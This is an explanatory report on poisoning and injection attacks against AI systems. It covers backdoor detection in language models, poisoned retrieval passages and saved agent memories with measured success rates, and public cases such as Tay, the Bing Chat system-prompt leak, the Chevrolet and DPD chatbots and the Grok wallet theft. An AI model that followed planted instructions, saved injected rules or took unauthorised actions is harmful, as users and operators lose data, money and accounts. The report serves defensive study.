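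This direction gave a triggered prompt a higher score than a normal one 99.3% of the time. The detection rate may differ from that figure, because it and the false-alarm rate both depend on the cutoff a defender chooses. The tests covered backdoors for insecure code and for insults. One of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the same measure, which suggests these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warns that the way it planted them may have caused this.

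Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a public model they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the backdoor, because those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers $l$:

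$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is a model's activation vector at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. A large difference suggests that the suspect model learned something the clean model didn't. Prompts related to the trigger also score highly, so a defender can find the right topic without guessing the trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and a search for a fixed trigger string would miss that backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' approach also seems less suited to such cases, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoor they had trained.

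The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for backdoors, censored topics and other hidden behaviours. The researchers report the quality of the ranking but not detection or false-alarm rates, and they deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether anything is wrong.

Finding traces of a trigger doesn't necessarily give the defender a way to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features didn't control the behaviour the trigger caused. Suppressing certain other features stopped that behaviour. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the method is more useful for disabling a known backdoor than for finding a new one.

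Questioning the model directly is simpler but less reliable. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every evaluation of the standard attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what an agent can do, for instance by requiring approval for risky commands. Such limits work against both data poisoning and prompt injection because they don't depend on knowing why a model tries to run a command.

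### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model therefore has to consider poisoning of that model as well as of its own data. The article doesn't set a maximum amount of poisoning or require a particular scan.

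NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aims and means. Its suggested defences include cleaning the data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the trained model. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance with no pass-or-fail test, but it gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary.

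## Poisoning what a model retrieves, remembers and learns from users

A developer can inspect a training set before using it, but three other data sources keep changing after a model's release: the documents it searches, the notes it saves, and the ratings and usage reports that influence its later behaviour. An attacker who alters any of these can change the model's answers without waiting for a new model.

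### Retrieved documents

Suppose employees often ask the company's assistant which bidders have a clean safety record. The crooked contractor gets a document into the company's files that falsely says a rival has lost its safety certificate. The document contains no instructions.

As in EchoLeak, the search software compares the question's vector with that of each stored passage. The model receives only the passages with the highest similarity scores, often the top five. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. It must score high enough to be retrieved, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when it is the only passage the model reads.

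The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would score well but wouldn't answer it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted passage from two pieces of text. One matches the question, and the other, written by a language model, asserts the false answer. In the simplest version, the first piece is the question itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the search software or the model. With five such passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on one set of questions. The planted passages made up about 0.0002% of the collection, but they had to outrank only the few genuine passages on the same subject.

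Many systems now add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and picks the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker trained only on harmless documents cut the success rate of the 2024 attack from 72.6% to 34.8%. They also added the question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage an attacker gains by copying the question into a passage. They then wrote more effective poisoned passages, which opened with the false answer, sounded like an encyclopedia and stayed on the subject. These succeeded 63.0% of the time. Changing about five characters in each passage to raise its reranker score increased the rate to 72.2%, though this required a copy of the reranker. A single passage of this kind still worked 58.6% of the time. These results come from small models, and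 the system answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly without an attack.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested larger models, using only questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack. The attacker could plant one passage. The table gives success rates on one of the paper's three question sets.

| What the planted passage does | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
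|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the false answer | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Cites invented experts | 87% | 60% | 38% |
| Presents the false answer as a recent update | 77% | 82% | 76% |
| Names the correct answer and explains it away | 89% | 69% | 44% |
| Uses a direct, instruction-style injection | 50% | 92% | 54% |

GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to the supposed update. This weakness is hard to remove through training, because companies connect models to a search step partly so that newer documents can override what the models learned. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it, so the table may overstate the harm.

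One defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote, as with separately trained classifiers. It cut the success rate of the explained-away answer on Mistral-7B from 89% to 17%. But in Yang and colleagues' test the rate fell only from 72.2% to 69.2%. The attacker had planted five passages per question, and on average about four of the five that reached the model were poisoned, so the poisoned answer won the vote. Another defence asks the model to weigh the passages against its own knowledge. That cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 79% to 68% on GPT-5-mini. It would presumably help little with the question about the rival's certificate, since the model never learned the answer in training.

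A poisoned document is easy to remove once found, and the next search will no longer return it. To help find such documents, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each document's source and logging every change to the collection. Operators can then look for sudden bulk additions, near-duplicates, and passages that are repeatedly retrieved for unrelated questions, though these checks would miss a single well-written passage.

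### Saved memories

A hostile document can keep affecting an agent after the user closes it if the agent saves part of it to memory. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid a rule in the middle of documents and worded it like a request from the user. When a user gave the agent one of these documents with an ordinary question, the agent answered the question and often saved the rule too. In one version, the rule was to add an outside account to new calendar events. When the user asked for an event in a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and invited the attacker. The effect resembles a backdoor triggered by a request for a calendar event, but the attacker did not alter the training data.

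Huang and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, in a simulated workplace. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In later sessions, the rule caused a leak in 81.7% of trials on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. Those later trials seem to have started with the rule already in memory. If so, the whole attack would succeed about 55% of the time on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results may not apply to Claude Code with Anthropic's models. A warning in the agent's instructions often kept the rule out of memory but gave little protection once the rule was there.

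Other attacks have reached memory by different routes. Chu cites MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent queries and gets false records into its memory 98.2% of the time. Shah and Kathrotia mention a web agent that saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites.

Agents make this easier by discarding the source of what they save. An agent may save an identical note that a user lives in Seattle whether the user said so or a stranger's web page did. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave agents notes whose source was missing, and the agents took actions the user hadn't authorised 50.3% of the time. In a separate test of the whole process, from conversation to saved note to action, the rate was 16.9%. Storing a label with each note to show whether the user, the assistant or a tool had supplied the claim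 reduced this to zero. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels, so the labels had little effect on performance, though these agents weren't very capable even without them.

Ordinary businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to leave a favourable note in an assistant's memory. Many websites put such links behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

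Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, but not how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Still, a planted note that makes an assistant trust a website could do more than its author intended, because the assistant may also trust comments that strangers leave there.

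Users of most assistants can read their saved memories in the settings and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests that security teams search email and chat for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember". An agent that works alone needs more thorough cleaning. Shah and Kathrotia note that undoing its file changes isn't enough, because a bad entry left in its memory or session history can come back in a later task.

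### Ratings and usage reports

Some systems adjust themselves according to how people rate their answers or how well their past choices worked. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, a famous early example of learning from the public going wrong. When a system learns from ratings or results, an attacker doesn't have to write any text for the model to read, because a click or a status report is enough.

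Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that chooses between software libraries according to how often each has worked for other users. The attacker sends false reports that a secure library failed and that a malicious one succeeded. Suppose the agent simply calculates

$$r = \frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{all reports}}$$

and the secure library has 950 successes in 1,000 genuine reports, or 95%. After 100 false failures, its score drops to 86%. The malicious library needs only 50 false successes, and no failures, to score 100%. The agent then recommends it to real users. If the library also does its advertised job, those users will send in genuine reports of success, and the attacker can stop.

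They describe a similar attack on ratings, in which a network of automated accounts gives a travel agent five stars whenever it picks a particular scam provider and one star whenever it picks a legitimate company. Both examples are illustrations, not experiments, so they don't show how many false reports a deployed system would tolerate. A score that gave less weight to libraries with few reports would resist the attack better than this simple ratio. Security detectors that retrain on live traffic have the same weakness.

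Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, a surge from one region, or a single account that reports most of the failures for one tool. They also recommend comparing the reports that users' software sent with those the company received, in case someone altered them on the way. If the company recorded where each report came from, it can delete the false ones and recalculate the scores. But if it has already trained a model on the false reports, it may have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

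### Web pages written to sway AI answers

An attacker can also publish pages on the open web and wait for AI search tools to find them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) tested 13 models by replacing some of their search results with fabricated ones promoting a product or service. The share of attacks that ended in a recommendation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assumed that the attacker's pages would appear in the results, so these figures don't account for how hard it is to get them there.

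Fabricated pages were especially persuasive when they appeared to be independent sources that agreed. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product 39% of the time when given one fabricated page, and 77% of the time when given three that looked independent. Repeating the same source three times made almost no difference, nor did changing where the planted pages appeared in the list. A prompt telling the model to scrutinise and cross-check its sources reduced Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate only to 24.6%.

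The best-known suspected campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing them. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* disputed this. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that this happened mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered, so searches found little else. Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the gap, since some of NewsGuard's were leading questions or requests for help spreading the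 claim.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) also supports the argument about thin coverage. It reports that AI security agents rejected false claims about well-documented software flaws but consistently accepted false claims about flaws discovered after the agents' training ended, if checking the claim meant running the software. This dependence on thin coverage is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can choose an obscure subject or invent one. Chen and colleagues made up add-ons for AI agents and planted three pages endorsing each. GPT-5.5 recommended the invented add-on in 16 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in a related test without any attack it wrongly rejected a genuine product in 8 of 10 cases. A model that rejects anything with few sources will also steer users away from genuine new products.

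### A false fact and a hidden command

The contractor's document about the rival's safety certificate could also contain a hidden instruction to forward the rival bids. The false statement is data poisoning, and the instruction is prompt injection. A system like CaMeL, which decides what an agent may do before the agent reads the document, could block the forwarding however persuasive the instruction was. It would still pass on the false statement, because the employee had asked about safety records. Checking the certificate against the issuer's register would expose the false statement but wouldn't stop the forwarding.

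Defences against commands can therefore work well while false facts get through. In the web search test, instructions hidden in a page succeeded 0.3% of the time on average across the 13 models, while a forged authority, backed by other pages that cited it, succeeded 37.2% of the time. Hiding the text doesn't explain the difference, since on Gemini 3 Flash hidden instructions worked 2.3% of the time and false evidence hidden in the same places worked 18.2% of the time. The reranker that Yang and colleagues tested also worked better against instructions. It cut the success of injected instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of ordinary misinformation only from 37.0% to 27.6%. However, the instruction-style passage was still the most effective of the five against GPT-5.2.

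One way to tell which defence applies is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model treated the whole document as information and followed no instructions in it. The false certificate claim would still work, but the instruction to forward the bids would fail. The "Summarize with AI" links use a command to plant a lasting claim, so they need both kinds of defence. New links have to be blocked, and the notes that assistants have already saved have to be deleted.

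## Documented abuse of public chatbots

Researchers carried out most of the successful attacks described so far. Outsiders have also abused public chatbots, and some of these cases are well documented because the people responsible posted the results.

### How much Tay learned

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American and was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft deleted many of them and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users.

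Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user dictated, without any learning. The usual story is instead that these users taught Tay to be racist, which would make the incident a case of data poisoning. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author reviewed the tweets and the discussion on the message board 4chan, gives a timeline. The first 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00 on launch day, and for hours its users goaded the bot without much effect. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on the repeat function, and five minutes later another user posted instructions for it on 4chan.

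Many of Tay's worst tweets seem to have simply repeated text that users dictated, and users then spread screenshots of them. A blogger first assumed that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

Some offensive tweets had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, attributes many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying but lists this one as unprompted. A later article in the database treats the same tweet as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a stronger claim. According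 to the copy of its entry on PromptRiskDB, users used the repeat function to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent people.

The Gervais tweet is weak evidence that Tay learned from users. A program that recombines phrases from a large body of text could produce such a sentence without any input from trolls. To show learning, someone would have to trace an unprompted tweet back to what users had said to Tay that day, and Microsoft hasn't published the logs. It is well established that Tay repeated what users said, and possible but unproven that it learned from them.

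Abusive users can corrupt chatbots that learn from them. The blog quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after launch. The logs pointed to one especially abusive user, and months later the bot still occasionally produced racist output.

### Instructions typed in public

Users can make a bot built on a large language model say what they want even if it has no function for repeating their words, because any sentence they type may work as an instruction. In September 2022, Twitter users got a remote-work bot run by the startup remoteli.io to recite its instructions and accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot went offline within days.

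In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's new Bing Chat to disregard its earlier instructions and print the text that came before the conversation. The chatbot printed a long list of rules, including one against disclosing its internal codename, Sydney. A second student got the same rules by posing as an OpenAI developer, which made it less likely that the model had invented them. Microsoft then confirmed that they were genuine and described them as controls it was still adjusting. The leak did Microsoft little damage, but it showed that a company shouldn't put anything in a system prompt that it isn't willing to see published.

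That December, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, instructed it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the bot accepted. Bakke posted the exchange, other people tried their own tricks, and the dealer removed the bot. Nobody got a car, and as far as anyone knows Bakke never tried to enforce the deal.

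In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get the delivery company DPD's chatbot to find a missing parcel or put him through to a person. He asked it to write a poem about how useless it was and to swear at him regardless of its rules, and it did both. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it switched off the AI part of the chat. The incident was closer to jailbreaking than the Chevrolet case was, since Beauchamp asked for language the bot was supposed to avoid.

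### Bots that control money

If a chatbot is connected to a cryptocurrency wallet, an attacker can use the same kind of trick to steal money. In 2024, a player talked the AI agent Freysa into transferring $47,000, but this wasn't theft because Freysa's makers had set it up as a game in which people paid to try to do that.

Another case often listed as a prompt injection probably wasn't one. On March 18, 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent a stranger about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The bot's account posted that it had been "baited" into the payment. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, its maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the AI and blamed unauthorised access. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes an intruder who got into the bot's dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts. The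 Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

If that account is right, the bot obeyed instructions that came through its operator's control panel, so even a model that perfectly separated its operator's instructions from everyone else's would have sent the money. The bot's post is poor evidence against the maintainer, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an event without any record of what caused it.

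The theft from Grok's wallet on May 4, 2026 is a much better example of injection. Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok's account had one, and anyone who could get the account to post the right instructions could spend from the wallet.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describe the attack. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which let it make transfers. The attacker then posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code. Grok translated it and replied publicly with a payment instruction in plain English that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker,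 who quickly sold them. Estimates of their value range from $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker deleted the original message, so its exact wording, and even the use of Morse code, are known only from other people's accounts.

Grok arguably did nothing unusual, since people often ask chatbots to translate things. Bankr made the serious mistake, because its software treated anything Grok posted as permission to spend. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this attack, but that the team lost the block when it rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block. It also offers owners optional controls, including a switch that stops replies on X from triggering transactions.

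Bankr said that about 80% of the funds were returned. BeInCrypto estimated the full amount at $174,000, which would leave about $35,000 unreturned. A group representing DRB holders disputed the friendly tone of Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had found out his personal details.

Later reports of breaches at Bankr don't necessarily belong in the same category. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* covers another breach that month, for which the company promised full repayment, but access to 14 wallets doesn't by itself imply that anyone fooled a model.

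### The support bot that reset passwords

The largest confirmed case involved plainly worded requests. In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. From April 17 to May 31, outsiders used it to take over Instagram accounts. According to early reporting by 404 Media, summarised in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), the hackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the bot to use their own email address.

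Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains why this worked. A user locked out of an account could ask the tool to email a password reset link, but a bug in separate code kept the system from checking that the email address matched the one on file. Anyone could receive a link for someone else's account, set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Early reports suggested that the hackers could also get past two-factor authentication, perhaps because those reports counted the emailed code as a second factor.

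The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, or about 450 a day. Meta says in its letter that its count for Nebraska is an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, and the same presumably applies to the total. According to SecurityWeek, the accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, and hackers reportedly sold some of the accounts. Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that an intruder could read private messages and sometimes get into linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta doesn't know what the intruders looked at.

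Meta turned off the tool on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users reset their passwords. It said the tool itself had "functioned as intended". Nobody had to override the bot's instructions, so that claim is defensible in a narrow sense, and by a strict definition this may not be prompt injection. But Meta had connected a chatbot to the password system without making sure that users' identities were verified outside the conversation. One line of code comparing two email addresses would have stopped all of these takeovers, however persuasive the request.

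Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti, who earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service bots. Some bots would email a transcript of the chat on request without properly checking who had asked. De Ceukelaire could get a company to send a phishing message from its own trusted address by forging a customer's email address and adding an instruction in the chat. The research was authorised and had no victims, but a criminal could have done the same.

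### Failures with no outside attacker

Lists of chatbot attacks often include cases that involved no attack. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had asked an honest question and believed the answer, so better defences against injection wouldn't have helped him.

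Some of Grok's well-known failures began inside xAI. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, promised stricter review of such changes and began publishing Grok's prompts. These cases concern who within a company can edit a system prompt, which is a separate security problem from prompt injection and data poisoning.

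In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said a code change had left it too ready to echo the views in users' posts. This third episode is harder to classify because the company made the change, but hostile users could then exploit it. Responsibility was divided in much the same way for Tay's repeat function.

### What the bot may do

The early attacks mostly hurt the operators, who looked foolish and switched the bot off. By 2026, attackers were taking tokens and Instagram accounts. The harm depended on what a chatbot's output could trigger, so the larger losses do not show that chatbots had become easier to fool. The Chevrolet bot agreed to everything the attacker asked, but it could not transfer a car. If the dealer had connected it to a system that issued binding contracts, the same conversation could have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Grok only translated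 a message, but the loss was far larger because another program would act on the translation.

As with the data thefts from workplace assistants, an operator could have estimated the worst case before launch by listing the bot's permissions. The trend is based on only a handful of cases, though. People still embarrass chatbots for fun, but those stories are less likely to make the news now.

### How incident databases choose their cases

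The AI Incident Database accepts only incidents that someone has already reported elsewhere. It groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one as "variants". The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies news stories. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) instead catalogues methods of attack, and Law notes that it draws on security teams' demonstrations and academic research as well as real events. It grades individual techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and it also labels its case studies. In PromptRiskDB's copy, the Tay entry is an "incident", while the entry on poisoning web-scale datasets is an "exercise". A count of entries that ignores these labels would mix research with real attacks.

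All three favour cases that somebody wanted to publicise. Users have good reason to post about making a delivery bot swear, but a company that refunds a defrauded customer would rather keep it quiet. The Meta total is public largely because American states require companies to report breaches of personal data, a requirement that might not apply to a bot that gave away money or discounts. Security companies also benefit from publicity. Trend Micro submitted its own discovery to ATLAS as a case study, and Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems, wrote one of the two reports behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, on the theft from Grok's wallet.

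Counting entries also ignores their severity, since a rude poem and 20,225 compromised accounts can each be one incident. Entries may be misclassified too. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both a dashboard breach and "malicious prompts", so a researcher searching for prompt injections could easily include that incident but might leave out the Meta case as an ordinary login bug. OWASP's finding that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents relies on public databases, so it could reflect an undercount or an overcount.

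## Attacks on face and voice recognition

Meta's support bot handed over control of Instagram accounts because no other part of the system checked who was asking. Banks, tax offices and phone makers often check identity with a camera or microphone. The person being checked supplies the image or sound, so an impostor can supply a false one.

### From a face to a decision

*On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026), describes the usual steps in face recognition. A neural network finds the face in a camera image and marks the eyes, nose and mouth, and software uses these points to crop and straighten the picture. Another network, the liveness check, detects whether a living person is in front of the camera or only a photograph or screen. A further network turns the face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers,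 often 512. Developers train this network to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person and different embeddings to pictures of different people.

When someone enrols, the system stores one or more embeddings as that person's template. At each later attempt it computes a new embedding and accepts the person if the distance to the template is within a threshold $\delta$:

$$d(e_{\text{new}}, e_{\text{template}}) \le \delta$$

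Voice recognition works in much the same way, with a microphone and a recording of speech.

A system can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets in the wrong person, and a false rejection turns away the right one. Suppose the company puts a face camera on the room where it keeps its bids, and tests it with ten attempts by one employee and ten by other people. Eight of the employee's attempts give distances of 0.7 or less, and the other two give 0.9 and 1.1. The two closest attempts by other people give 0.8 and 1.0, and the rest give 1.2 or more.

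| Threshold | Employee's attempts rejected | Other people's attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1.15 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two sets of distances overlap. Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally frequent (10% here). In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) measured equal error rates of 0.9 to 3.0% for three face networks, each combined with three ways of comparing a face with a template.

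False acceptance rates usually measure how often a system accepts strangers who present their own faces and make no effort to deceive it. Resemblance alone can raise these rates considerably. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* covers a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which the median system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones. A low false acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who can manufacture the input.

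### Where the attacks enter

| Point in the pipeline | Attack | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor | Presentation attack | The face or voice that the sensor captures |
| Between the sensor and the software | Camera injection | The video or images that the software receives |
| Enrolment | Morphing | The photograph behind the template |
| Training | Data poisoning | How a network handles faces with a trigger |
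| Template updates | Template poisoning | The template, a little at a time |

The attacker supplies the input to a face recognition system, as with a language model, but the system doesn't follow instructions. It processes a sentence printed on a mask as more pixels, and the worst it can do is misidentify someone. Camera injection is therefore unrelated to prompt injection, and defences that separate instructions from data don't work against it. Backdoors can affect both kinds of system, since they form in training in much the same way.

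In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a screen, or plays a recording to a microphone. Camera injection bypasses the camera, often with software that poses as a camera or a phone, according to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that attackers have a reason to do this because good liveness checks easily recognise a screen held up to the camera.

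A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If their embeddings are 1.4 apart and a morph falls halfway between them, it is 0.7 from each, and a system with a threshold of 0.95 will accept both people. Real morphs rarely land exactly halfway. A liveness check at the door doesn't help, because each person turns up with a living face. The attack exploits enrolment processes that accept a submitted photograph instead of taking one. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) points out that each morph works only for the attacker whose face went into it, and that its makers often don't design it to pass a liveness check.

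### Face checks and fraud

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described how a group had defeated the face check of China's State Taxation Administration. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, presumably because the liveness check looked for these movements. Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids* (2021) adds that the suspects used a phone that bypassed its own camera and fed in the videos, which makes this a camera injection attack. A shell company then issued false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million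 yuan (roughly $76 million). The group probably earned much less than that, though some headlines gave it as the amount stolen.

A US fraud during the pandemic got past a different check, in which ID.me, a company that verified identities for government agencies, compared each applicant's face with a driving licence. Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey claimed unemployment benefits from California under other people's names. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* reports the charge that he used fake licences from several states and a large, curly orange wig to obtain $900,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* records his sentence, which also covered a second pandemic fraud.

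The face on the licences was apparently Jaklitsch's own. If so, the face comparison and the liveness check both gave correct results, but the software accepted forged documents. This weakness is common. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that in a 2025 government test of seven document checkers, only one met the target for rejecting false documents and none was robust overall.

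SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a Spanish case from August 2026, in which the national police arrested a man accused of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He was allegedly trying to obtain digital certificates, which can be used to sign legally recognised documents. He allegedly used face-changing software during live video checks, along with forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated their security features. The software failed briefly, revealing his real face on camera. The report doesn't give the number of successful attempts.

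The evidence for some larger claims is weaker. In Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face*, the founder of a security company describes a fraudster who used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026), published on the website of a firm that sells face recognition, says a cloned voice helped move about €95 million out of an Italian bank. Neither is a court or police source. The Italian theft, as CaraComp tells it, seems to have involved a phone call that fooled a person. That kind of fraud can happen at a bank that doesn't use voice recognition, and the bank's best protection is to call back on a known number.

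### A pair of glasses as a trigger

An attacker who can tamper with a face recognition system's training data can impersonate someone without a convincing copy of their face. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames. They added 57 images of other faces with a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one target person. The trained network then identified around 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the target, but never did so for faces with different glasses. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5 and 98%, about the same as the 97.83% achieved by a network trained without the added images.

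The 57 poisoned images were less than 0.01% of the data, but an average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so the poison would have been around a tenth of everything labelled as that person. Even so, a filter that removed the 5% most unusual images caught none of the poison in the two attacks the researchers tested it on.

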